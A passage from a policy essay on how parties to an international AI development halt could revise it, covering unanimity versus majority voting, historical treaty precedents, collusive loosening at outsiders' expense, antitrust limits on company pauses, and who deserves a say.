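| Members who must agree | Cost of losing votes | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Here the member should want a rule that requires nine of the ten members to agree. Agreement is much harder to reach when all ten must consent, because any one of them can hold out. Under a weaker rule, a group faced with an outrageous demand can seek another member's agreement instead, but under unanimity it has no one else to turn to. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where a fifth of the nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. An owner offered fair compensation there will hesitate to hold out for more, because too few neighbours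 may join the protest.

The same effect appears in the calculation for 33 states. A change's chance of passing would rise from 18% to 50% if it could pass despite one refusal, and to 92% if it could pass despite three.

If losing a vote did ten times as much harm, the totals in the table would be 81, 42, 23 and 9, and the member should insist on unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock draw this conclusion for decisions that could severely damage someone, such as changes to property rights. They add that a person who cannot get something close to a veto may prefer to have no collective decision and put up with the harm others do by acting separately. Similarly, a government might rather stay in the race than join a halt that lets its rivals decide later how much AI it may develop.

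On Buchanan and Tullock's account, groups whose members differ sharply find it hard to agree, but their members fear one another too much to accept less than unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock advise such groups to make fewer decisions together. The United States and China are a clear example, and this advice would favour a narrow agreement between them, perhaps a cap on the largest training runs and little else. Buchanan and Tullock also advise keeping the group small. That would make a halt easier to revise, but the risks from AI reach far beyond any small group.

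Buchanan and Tullock think rational bargainers will eventually reach an agreement that captures all the available mutual gains, since everyone has a reason to keep talking until then. They are less hopeful about the time and effort this takes. Delay in a zoning dispute wastes some time and legal fees, but when a cap loosens by itself, the parties may agree to tighten it too late to prevent the training run that made tightening necessary.

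Their treatment of unanimity also has a gap here. It counts the harm to members who lose a vote as falling to zero, and it includes the harm from a blocked change only as a cost of bargaining. Rae (1975) argues against the ideal of decision by consent because people cannot escape being vulnerable to the authority of others. A party that wants a stricter cap and cannot get one is vulnerable in this way. It has to live with the more capable models that the old cap now permits, even though it never consented to them.

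### When the loser of a vote can ignore it

States that lose a vote often don't have to obey the result, unlike householders who lose a vote on zoning. Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, work out which voting rule states should choose when nobody can force them to comply.

In their model, a group faces a series of proposals, each of which works only if every member takes part. On each proposal some members gain and others lose, and none of them knows in advance which side it will be on. If a court could enforce the votes, the group would usually do best with some form of majority rule. Without a court, a member that loses a vote will comply only if future cooperation is worth more to it than what it loses by complying today.

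Suppose three states are each equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal. If the group carries it out, a state that favours it gains 1 and a state that opposes it loses 1. Under majority rule, the chance that all three are in favour is one in eight, and each then gains 1. The chance that exactly two are in favour is three in eight, and the average gain is then a third. Each decision is therefore worth 0.25 to a state on average. Under unanimity, the group acts only when all three are in favour, so each decision is worth 0.125 on average.

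A state that has just been outvoted loses 1 if it complies. If it defies the vote, cooperation ends and it loses the value of all later decisions. If it gives each decision a fraction δ of the weight of the one before, those later decisions are worth 0.25 × δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 1 only when δ is at least 0.8. States with a δ below 0.8 therefore cannot sustain majority rule. They do better with unanimity, under which no state has to comply against its will.

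A high δ can come from patience, stable governments or frequent decisions. A halt agreement seems to lack all three, since governments change, the advantage from racing may come quickly, and major revisions would be rare. The stakes are also high. If one rare proposal would leave the loser worse off by 2 instead of 1, δ has to be about 0.89. Maggi and Morelli find that when δ is middling, a group should decide sensitive matters unanimously and technical ones by majority, as the European Union does. For a halt, that would mean unanimity on the cap and perhaps a majority on the paperwork for inspections.

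Their result also counts against the compromise of requiring nine votes out of ten, which looked best in the table. A state that loses a nine-to-one vote is just as tempted to ignore the outcome as one that loses six to four. Raising the threshold to anything short of unanimity does not reduce that temptation. If the group cannot sustain the majority rule that would suit it best, it should require unanimity.

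Maggi and Morelli find that similar interests make majority rule more workable, because the members get more from cooperating and have more to lose by defying a vote. The rivals in an AI race do not have very similar interests, so this too points to vetoes for them.

Several of the model's assumptions fit a halt badly. The United States and China have a fair idea which side of a future vote they will be on, because one is ahead and the other is catching up. The model also assumes that a failed proposal leaves everything as it was. Under a halt, when a proposal to tighten the cap fails, the cap grows weaker each year, so the model understates the harm a veto does. If chips could reliably enforce a vote, the losing side's temptation to defy it would no longer matter, removing one of the main arguments for unanimity. But a government that feared losing such votes might never let the chips be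 installed.

In the 2003 working version of the article, Maggi and Morelli suggest that if some members had less to lose from a break-up, the best arrangement for middling values of δ would give a veto only to the more powerful members. They offer this as an intuition, without a proof. The arrangement resembles the later MIRI draft, in which only the Executive Council has to agree.

### The import duty under the Articles of Confederation

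Article XIII of the United States' first constitution allowed no change unless Congress agreed to it and the legislature of every state confirmed it (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, *Articles of Confederation*). Congress had no power to tax. It had paid for much of the War of Independence by printing money, and when that money became nearly worthless, it had to ask the states for funds.

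In February 1781 Congress asked the states for a 5% duty on imports to pay the war debts. According to the center's *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties, 3 February 1781* (2024), the duty could have taken effect without the consent of any state whose legislature the fighting prevented from meeting. But the Articles of Confederation came into force less than a month later and turned the request into an amendment that needed all thirteen states. By the autumn of 1782 every state except Rhode Island had ratified it. In December, after attempts to persuade Rhode Island had failed, Virginia withdrew its ratification and the proposal was dead. Any group that collects consents one by one runs the risk that early supporters will change their minds while everybody waits for the last. A halt agreement could reduce this risk by making each acceptance of an amendment binding for, say, a year.

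Congress tried again in April 1783 with several concessions. The duty would last at most 25 years and pay only for the war debt, and the states would appoint the collectors. The center's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024) shows that nothing in the plan would take effect until every state had accepted it. After that, no state or group of states could revoke it without the agreement of all the states or of a majority in Congress. Congress wanted to rule out unilateral revision of the tax, but any one state could block the plan by refusing to accept it.

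This time New York blocked the federal duty. New York had accepted the 1781 duty while British troops occupied its harbour. By the time it considered the new proposal, it was collecting its own duty on imports through the harbour. That duty supplied between a third and over half of the state's revenue, according to Johnson's *Impost Begat Convention*. Much of the money came from people in New Jersey and Connecticut, who bought goods that had passed through the port. New York eventually offered to accept the federal duty on conditions, including that it could pay Congress in its own paper money. Congress needed to repay Dutch lenders, who had no use for New York's paper, and it treated the conditions as a refusal.

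Rhode Island's stated objection was that any federal tax would violate its sovereignty. Supporters of New York's position made the same argument, but the state also had a strong financial reason to keep the existing arrangement. Both states count as sincere holdouts in the sense used here because they preferred the existing terms, even if their motives were not high-minded. A party to a halt could similarly benefit from an outdated limit. If its researchers were the best at getting more capability out of a fixed amount of compute, it would want the compute cap to stay where it was.

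The states' contributions meanwhile dwindled, and the last request before the Constitution, in 1786, brought in nothing. The convention that met in Philadelphia the next year gave up on amending the Articles and wrote a new constitution. RAND's *Must All Join?* quotes Article VII of the new constitution, which made ratification by nine states enough to establish the new government among those nine. James Madison admitted in *Federalist No. 40* that the convention had departed from its instructions on this point. He argued that it would be absurd to leave the fate of twelve states to the perversity or corruption of a thirteenth, and that people remembered how a sixtieth of the population had recently defeated a measure that the rest approved.

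Once nine states could adopt the Constitution without the rest, a state could no longer preserve the old terms by refusing. More than 70% of the delegates to New York's ratifying convention had won their seats as opponents of the Constitution, but the new union formed without New York while they debated. New York City might have seceded to join it, leaving the rest of the state with no port, and the convention ratified. Rhode Island held out longer. According to the National Archives' *Rogue Island*, Congress twice postponed treating it as a foreign country for trade. On 18 May 1790 the Senate passed a bill to restrict trade with Rhode Island, and the state ratified eleven days later.

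Johnson thinks the confederation would probably have survived with small changes if Congress had obtained its import duty, but acknowledges that this is speculation. If Johnson is right, the holdouts lost far more of their sovereignty by blocking the duty than they would have lost by accepting it. Governments that can veto changes to a halt agreement might consider this, because a party that blocks every modest change gives the others more reason to start again without it.

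The American states could bypass the unanimity rule in the Articles of Confederation because nine states could form a useful union by themselves and the other four had reason to fear exclusion. In a halt, a state left outside is free to race. The other parties could proceed without a small country that has few chips and put pressure on it later, as Congress did with Rhode Island, but they could not proceed without the United States or China. A bypass also weakens the promise of a veto. The Articles declared the union perpetual and the unanimity rule binding, yet the states dropped the rule after six years. If the parties to a halt expected the same, a small state would have little reason to rely on its veto.

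### Payments, packages and deadlines

The simplest way to win over a holdout is to pay it. This works best when the holdout's loss is easy to estimate, for example if a lower cap would stop a country from using a data centre for training. Payment works less well once other states notice it. In Maggi and Morelli's model, transfers make majority rule possible for somewhat less patient states, but a state that favours a proposal may vote against it to collect compensation, and one that owes compensation may not pay. The parties to a halt could limit the haggling by fixing a scale of compensation in the original agreement, before anybody knows who will claim it. Chips and access to advanced models are the obvious forms of compensation, but both would undo part of any tightening of the agreement.

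A package deal can work without payments. Suppose one change leaves A better off by 2 and B worse off by 1, and another leaves B better off by 2 and A worse off by 1. Each would fail in a separate vote, but together they leave both parties better off by 1. The American plan of 1783 was such a package, combining the duty with other contributions from the states and a new way of sharing expenses. New York's quarrel with one part was enough to hold up the rest. Members of the World Trade Organization have likewise let their moratorium on digital tariffs lapse over unrelated disputes. Packages suit two parties that each want something from the other, but with 33 parties, every added item gives somebody a new reason to refuse.

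Buchanan and Tullock suggest the opposite approach, dividing a large decision into small ones. When two traders exchange goods in steps, less remains to be gained at each step, so neither has much reason to bluff. The parties to a halt could adjust the cap a little every few months, so that no single vote would be worth blackmailing anyone over. This would require more votes and give a sincere holdout more chances to refuse, but each failed vote would do less damage.

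A deadline puts pressure on the side with more to lose if it passes without a deal. Rhode Island largely ignored deadlines until Congress was ready to enforce one. If a halt expires when talks fail, the deadline helps the party least worried about a race. If failed talks instead lead to a lower cap, the deadline helps those who want tighter limits, and a strategic holdout that would lose from the lower cap has to reach a deal in time.

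### Whether a veto is worth its price

The best reply to these objections to the veto is that without it there may be no halt to revise. A government that is wary of its rivals may well refuse to sign if they could later vote to freeze it in second place, as Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning predicts.

Whether to grant a state a veto depends on how much the veto affects its decision to join. Suppose a race is worth 0, a halt that the parties keep up to date is worth 2, and a halt that becomes outdated is worth 1. If China has a veto, the halt has a 50% chance of staying up to date, so it is worth 1.5 on average once China has signed. Without the veto, the chance is 90% and the average is 1.9. Granting the veto is worthwhile if it raises the chance that China signs by more than about a quarter, for example from 40% to above 51%. If an outdated halt is worth no more than a race, the averages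 are 1 and 1.8, and the veto has to raise a 40% chance to above 72%.

A veto could plausibly decide whether the United States or China joins. Either could wreck the halt by staying out, and neither is likely to let the other's allies outvote it on a matter of national survival. A veto is much less likely to decide whether the thirtieth signatory joins, since that state has few chips and may sign for the trade benefits or under pressure from an ally. Giving it a veto would add another possible holdout to attract a state that would probably have joined anyway. Smaller states still need some protection against the large ones, but a veto over every change would let any one of them block a revision the others need.

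A wary state may not need a veto over every kind of change. The country leading the race mostly fears that looser limits would let its rival catch up, while the follower fears that tighter limits would lock in the gap. Letting a majority tighten the cap would reassure the leader but alarm the follower, which might ask for a guarantee that any cut apply equally to both. Treating silence as consent would deal with inattentive governments, and temporary emergency cuts would deal with sudden discoveries, but neither can overcome a great power's deliberate refusal.

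## How parties can agree to loosen the halt at others' expense

A holdout can block a change that would help everyone, but every member of the revising group may also want a change that leaves the rest of the world worse off. Requiring unanimity doesn't prevent such a change, because members don't have to consider outsiders' losses.

A stricter condition, the outsider-loss test, would allow a revision only if the revising group's total gain exceeds outsiders' total loss. Suppose a revision gives A and B 5 each instead of 3, a total gain of 4. It satisfies the consent rule whether outsiders lose nothing or 40, but it passes the outsider-loss test only if they lose less than 4. Even this test is lenient, since nobody has to compensate outsiders for their losses.

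### How much risk two countries would accept

Suppose the agreement lets the United States and China lift the halt if both consent. They have about 1.75 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people, or 21.1%. Suppose also that resuming development would bring 1 unit of benefit, all to these two countries, and a probability p of a catastrophe that does 100 units of harm worldwide. If the harm fell evenly on everyone alive, Americans and Chinese would bear 21.1 units of it.

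If everybody's losses count, resuming is worthwhile only when 100p is less than 1, that is, when the risk p is below 1%. If the two governments count only their own people's losses, they will resume whenever 21.1p is less than 1, or at any risk below 4.7%. They therefore accept about 4.7 times the risk that a full count allows. This multiple is 1 divided by 0.211, their people's share of the losses, so it doesn't depend on the numbers chosen for the benefit and the catastrophe.

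At a risk of 4%, for example, the world's expected loss is 4. The two countries bear 0.84 of it and gain 1, for a joint net gain of 0.16, while outsiders lose the other 3.16.

The figure of 4.7 depends on several assumptions, and the most doubtful is that outsiders get none of the benefit. If the revising group receives a share u of the benefit and bears a share s of the harm, the multiple is u/s. New medicines and cheaper software would spread beyond the two countries. If the two kept 60% of the benefit, the multiple would fall to 2.8. If they kept less than 21%, they would refuse some loosening that would leave the world as a whole better off.

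The calculation also assumes that both governments estimate the risk correctly and give full weight to each of their own citizens. It leaves out people not yet born, whom extinction would also harm.

The 4.7 figure is also calculated as if the two countries were one decision-maker, though each has its own veto. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it bears about four times as much of the harm. If the two split the benefit equally, China would refuse any risk above about 3%, while the United States would accept up to 12%. At a risk of 4%, China would lose 0.18 by resuming and the United States would gain 0.34. But if the United States paid China 0.25, both would be better off and China would sign, removing the last obstacle to a revision that would leave outsiders worse off by 3.16.

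A larger revising group bears more of the harm itself.

| Revising group | Share of the world's people | Multiple of the risk a full count allows |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 21% | 4.7 |
| China and all NATO members | 29% | 3.5 |
| United States, China and India | 39% | 2.6 |
| Every country | 100% | 1 |

Adding India makes the revising group care about more of the harm than adding the 31 other members of NATO would, and it creates one new possible holdout instead of 31. If that is the aim, a few populous countries are a better choice than many small allies. The table again assumes that the group receives all of the benefit and shares it so that each member gains.

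### Leaders, side deals, officials and shared mistakes

The strongest parties could raise their own limits and leave everyone else's in place. For example, the United States and China could allow themselves training runs of 10²⁶ operations while other countries stayed at 10²⁴. They could defend this as a safety measure, since inspectors can watch two large projects more easily than thirty, and they might be right. But the other countries would share the danger and come to depend on two suppliers of advanced AI. The later MIRI draft would permit this change because it requires only the consent of the two-member council.

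A great power can refuse an arrangement that loosens the halt at its expense. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. Brazil or Indonesia would have much less to threaten with and might have to accept third place permanently.

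Some of the parties may instead make a side deal that changes the terms only between themselves. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the treaty provides for it. If the treaty neither provides for it nor prohibits it, the side deal must meet two conditions:

- it does not affect the other parties' rights or obligations under the treaty;
- it does not depart from a provision that is essential to the purpose of the treaty as a whole.

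The parties to the side deal must normally notify the others. A deal between A and B to train above the cap would fail both conditions, because C joined in return for a promise that A and B would stay below it. The lawyers who drafted Article 41 gave disarmament treaties as their example of agreements that a few parties cannot rewrite among themselves. A halt with many parties therefore has some legal protection against side deals, unless its drafters permit them. The article does not protect countries that never joined. If the United States and China are the only parties, any deal between them is an ordinary amendment.

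Officials may also approve a revision that serves themselves or their industry. Suppose the benefit of resuming arrives within three years but the risk is spread evenly over ten. A government that expects to leave office after three years, and ignores what happens later, counts only 30% of its own people's expected losses. For the United States and China together, this would raise the multiple from 4.7 to about 16. An official who hopes for a job at an AI company may count even less. The outsiders in this case include most of the revising countries' own citizens, so adding more governments to the group would not solve the problem.

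Finally, all the parties may share an honest error. They may sign a revision because they believe safety research has made larger models safe for everybody, then discover that it has not. A shared error differs from a collusive revision because nobody meant to shift harm onto others, but outsiders suffer the same loss and cannot distinguish the two by looking at the signatures.

Requiring several signatures catches an error only if the signers make different mistakes. Suppose each of two governments has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a revision safe. Both are wrong 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they rely on the same tests of the same models. If half of each government's mistakes come from evidence they share, both are wrong about 5% of the time. An independent finding on safety would therefore help only if the people making it used different evidence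 or methods.

### The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to a small navy with no submarines. Britain and France were both parties. In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany would rearm, in breach of the treaty. In June, Britain made an agreement with Germany without the consent of France or Italy. It permanently allowed Germany a fleet of up to 35% of the Royal Navy's total tonnage. Germany could also have up to 45% of Britain's submarine tonnage, or up to 100% if Germany decided that circumstances required it.

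Both signatories expected to gain. Germany got a lawful fleet and hoped for an alliance with Britain. Britain got a ceiling on a navy that it expected Germany to build anyway. France, which had no vote, lost a limit it had fought for. The agreement also damaged the common front against German rearmament that Britain, France and Italy had formed two months earlier.

Britain defended the agreement by arguing that the old limits had already failed, so the alternative was a German navy with no ceiling. That was a serious argument. German shipyards were small, and when war began in 1939 the fleet was still well below the 35% that the agreement allowed, so the loss to France was probably more political than naval. But a government can always claim that a limit is about to collapse and that a looser one is better than nothing. In 1935 Britain decided on its own whether that was true, although France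 had a strong interest in the answer.

Britain did not get a lasting ceiling either. In December 1938 Germany used the submarine clause to claim parity in submarines, and on 28 April 1939 Hitler cancelled the agreement. The two governments had replaced an older limit with a looser one that Germany could end unilaterally. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if the parties relaxed a well-enforced cap in return for new promises with weaker enforcement.

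### The investment protections that outlasted withdrawal

Governments often sign investment treaties that let a foreign investor take the host state to arbitration if it treats the investment unfairly. Many of these treaties have a sunset clause, which keeps protecting existing investments for ten or twenty years after either state withdraws. The clause is meant to reassure investors whose projects take decades to pay off, such as power stations.

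In May 2020, 23 member states of the European Union signed a treaty that ended more than a hundred investment treaties among themselves. It also cancelled their sunset clauses, which keep protecting investors after a treaty ends, including some still in effect from treaties that had ended earlier. No state could have escaped a sunset clause by withdrawing alone, but the states that had written the clauses could remove them together without the investors' consent.

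The states had a respectable reason, because in 2018 the EU's highest court had ruled, in a dispute between Slovakia and the insurer Achmea, that an arbitration clause of this kind conflicted with EU law. The treaty did not affect finished arbitrations and made transitional arrangements for pending ones, and investors could still go to national courts. But the states also freed themselves from possible claims, and investors who had counted on twenty years of access to arbitration lost it. It is hard to say how far the states acted out of legal duty and how far out of convenience, and the same would often be true of parties that loosened a halt.

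The precedent matters for any promise meant to survive one party's departure from the halt. For example, the parties might promise that inspectors will stay in a country's data centres for ten years after it leaves, but they could jointly delete that clause the next day. An irrevocable right for a neutral state would be harder to remove, but the Vienna Convention's rule on such rights covers states, not private people.

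### When the parties are companies

Companies could agree to a halt without waiting for governments, but they bear even less of the harm from loosening it than governments do. A company can't lose more than everything it owns, so a catastrophe worse than that doesn't add to its losses. If the companies' owners and staff made up 1% of the world's population and received half the benefit of resuming, their share of the benefit would be 50 times their share of the population.

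Governments normally use competition law (antitrust law in the US) to stop companies from colluding at the public's expense. But under that law the halt itself is suspect, even before anyone tries to loosen it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds outright, without considering any justification, and a typical example is an agreement to limit output. An agreement among rivals to stop developing and releasing products looks very much like one.

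The most developed proposal for a pause among companies comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. As Felstead describes it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test leading models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
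5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the scheme defines.

The legal risk varies with how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk, because a case under Section 1 needs an agreement. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor who triggers the pauses, the companies have a better defence than if they contract with each other, though one company's failed test still reduces another's output. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most risk. Yet firmer commitments also tend to make a halt more credible. Felstead points out that the commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists.

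Safety might not be a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition gives better results. Felstead accepts that a court might treat a monitored pause more leniently, because the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the proven loss.

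Revision would create new legal risks, because companies meeting to change the safety thresholds would be rivals discussing when each might sell its next product. A change that freed the largest companies but left newcomers under the old limit would be especially suspect, since it would protect the leaders from competition. But if all the companies lowered the thresholds together and resumed, they would be increasing output, which antitrust law generally favours, even if the new models endangered people who had never bought anything from them. Antitrust law is built to protect competition and customers and has no obvious way of counting risks to everyone else, so it would be a poor safeguard against loosening by the whole industry.

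### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide. They say the companies made the agreement mostly on 12 September. Amodei published the essay on pacing that day, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly replied in agreement. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money.

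The court had apparently not ruled on the claim by early December. The plaintiffs will probably have difficulty proving that there was an agreement. They have to show that an essay and several public replies were more than executives sharing an opinion, and the essay committed Anthropic only to letting evaluators in. Future plaintiffs challenging a signed halt with inspectors and penalties would not have that difficulty.

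Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, gave a broader reason for the case, saying that AI could "kill us all" if self-serving private agreements control its safety. That is an outsider's complaint, though the legal claim is about the value of a subscription. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to the companies setting the pace among themselves, but not to their asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

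### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think the work had to wait for an exemption or for legislation. Others saw the request as a way to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. He worried that the regulations would be barriers to entry, protecting the companies already in the lead. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

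The exemption has had some support in Congress. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the negotiations. But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate. The administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which says the companies are seeking a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. That is much broader than Amodei's waiver for conversations, and some of the disagreement may come from people having different requests in mind.

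In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, most of the antitrust specialists who responded took a middle position, opposing a formal exemption but saying that guidance from the authorities would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks companies have more room to cooperate under current law than the dispute suggests.

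Agency guidance has an advantage over a statute when the parties to an agreement can revise it. One of the specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. If the Justice Department approved a halt on stated terms, the companies would risk losing that approval by changing the terms to suit themselves. But while a statute could stop private plaintiffs and state governments from suing, a letter from the department does not, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' case.

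Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds. Developers who stop because the law requires it are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. They also could no longer loosen the halt by agreeing among themselves, though they could still lobby Congress to loosen it.

### Whether rivals who fear each other would collude

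A defender of unanimity could say that this exaggerates the danger. The United States and China distrust each other, and a joint loosening has to leave both better off. Either country will refuse if it thinks the other would gain more, and outsiders benefit from that refusal.

Rivalry does have this effect if it is strong enough. Suppose again that the two countries split the benefit of resuming equally, but that China counts every unit the United States gains as a loss of two thirds of a unit. China's benefit then shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.17, and it will refuse any risk above about 1%, the same limit that a full count sets. If China minds American gains even more, it will be stricter than outsiders need. But the same rivalry would also block many revisions that are good for everybody.

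This protection disappears when the rivals can both gain at a third party's expense. Britain and Germany signed their naval agreement despite their rivalry and France's opposition, and were at war four years later. In 1967, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let them keep their nuclear weapons while most other states gave up the right to acquire any. Many of those states thought the treaty made them safer, so it was not plainly collusion, but it shows how well two enemies can cooperate when they both want to limit third countries. The United States and China might similarly agree that nobody else should have the most capable AI.

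The two parties' fear of each other protects outsiders best against a return to the race, because both parties would vote against it. They have much less reason to refuse a revision that allows supervised development. Such a revision could include inspectors, shared safety rules and careful limits on each side's head start, and still carry a 4% risk of catastrophe that only the two signatories would find worth taking.

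## Who is affected but has no vote on revision

If the United States and China decide that a 4% risk of catastrophe is worth taking, most of the people who bear the risk will have had no say. Asking them first would be fairer, but someone would have to decide whom to ask, how to ask and what happens if they refuse.

### The people outside the revising group

Some outsiders live in states that never joined. In Finke's scenario, China and all the NATO members sign, which leaves about 160 of the 193 UN members and about 71% of the world's people outside the agreement. Those states may develop AI themselves if they can get the chips, but they have no vote on whether the parties resume development.

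Other states join the agreement but not the group that can revise it. Under the later MIRI draft, every party except the United States and China is in this position. A revision can change these states' obligations as well as the risks they face.

The governments of the revising states vote on behalf of their citizens. In a democracy, citizens can remove a government that votes badly, but usually only after the revision has taken effect, and in an election that is also about taxes, prices and many other issues.

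No government represents people not yet born. About 130 million people are born each year, so by the end of a ten-year halt, more than a billion of the people alive would have been born under the agreement.

People who have no vote on revising the halt don't all want the same thing, so nobody who claims to speak for them can assume they all oppose loosening it. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone with such an illness today may want the halt lifted soon, while a healthy twenty-year-old has more years to lose in a catastrophe.

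### What entitles someone to a say

The broadest answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion, but he worried about its implications. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his own people should take part in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

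Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that everyone whom any possible outcome of a decision might affect should have a vote on it. The actual effects cannot determine who votes, because nobody can know whom a decision will affect until it is made. If the United States and China consider resuming development, for example, a farmer in Kenya may die if they go ahead but may notice nothing if they decide against it. On most matters, Goodin's rule would give the whole world a vote, at least through representatives. If that is impossible, Goodin's fallback is compensation under international law, which nobody could pay or receive after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

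Critics of the all-affected principle reply that being affected by a decision often gives people no right to help make it. The philosopher Robert Nozick gives the example of a rejected suitor, who may suffer badly but gets no vote on the marriage. Critics also object that a worldwide electorate would be unworkable and would make each vote almost worthless. Mark Warren responds in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) by limiting the principle to people's essential interests in developing their own lives and governing themselves. The more a decision affects those interests, the stronger a person's claim to influence it. People could exert that influence through public argument, legal standing or advocacy groups as well as through voting.

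With Warren's limits, the principle fits a halt quite well. Resuming AI development is not a private choice like marriage, and no interest is more essential than staying alive. If everyone faces about the same risk of death, giving people influence in proportion to their stakes means giving them equal influence. But the practical objection remains, since nobody can hold a world election each time the parties want to adjust a cap on training compute.

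The all-subjected principle is narrower, giving a say only to those who must obey the rules. Under a halt, these are mainly AI companies and their researchers, many of whom would profit from loosening it. A catastrophe could kill the Kenyan farmer, who would still have no say because the rules do not restrict farmers.

This principle can still apply across borders. In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin notes that states already claim the power to punish foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. A halt could restrict foreigners much more. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring other potential AI developers into the agreement, or suppress their work enough to remove the threat. A state that refused to join would then be subject to the limits anyway, and so would have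 a strong claim to a say in them. Goodin suggests that distant people could vote only on the laws that affect them, much as federations divide their powers. Under a halt, they might vote on raising the cap but not on how inspectors file their reports.

In *Who Should Decide?* (2024), Laura Valentini rejects both the all-affected and all-subjected principles as general rules. A householder may keep an intruder out without giving the intruder a vote, and a teacher may set an exam without the pupils' approval. She thinks that decision-makers should often consider affected people's interests, but that whether those people should also take part depends on the case. In *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024), Goodin and Arrhenius also find serious difficulties with the all-subjected principle, and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle.

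Valentini gives an example that is useful for thinking about a halt. As an Italian living in Britain, Valentini could not vote in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union or in that year's American presidential election. The American election probably mattered more, but being excluded from the referendum felt more unfair. Britain could easily have included long-term EU residents, and many of them had moved there on terms that the referendum might change. Valentini compares this to a contract, where either everyone bound by it takes part in changing it, or the change does not affect the rights and duties of those who don't.

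On this reasoning, a party without a seat in the revising group has an especially strong claim, because it accepted obligations that others can rewrite. A state that never joined has a similar claim if it gave something up because of the halt, such as its own AI program. The farmer's claim rests on the danger alone. Dismissing that claim because the farmer never signed anything would be strange, but it supports a duty to consider the farmer's interests more clearly than it supports a veto.

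### What the law gives outsiders

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent. The Convention protects such a state better against new obligations than against the loss of rights. The state must accept an obligation expressly in writing, and the parties normally need its consent to change that obligation later. If the parties grant it a right, the Convention presumes that it accepts, but they can later remove the right unless it was meant to be irrevocable.

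Many outside states would have no right under the treaty that a revision could take away. Under Article 36, they gain a right only if the parties intended to grant one, so a country that is merely safer because its neighbours have stopped training larger models has none. The drafters could change this by giving all states a right to have the cap observed. If they made that right irrevocable, each of some 160 outside states might claim a veto over raising the cap. The Convention has no rule for how a group of states would consent together, so the treaty would need its own, such as a majority vote.

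American contract law deals with a similar question between private people. Section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of that law, covers promises that two parties make for the benefit of a third person. Unless they agreed otherwise, they may change or cancel the promise until the beneficiary does one of the following:

- materially changes position in justified reliance on it;
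- sues to enforce it;
- accepts it at the request of either party.

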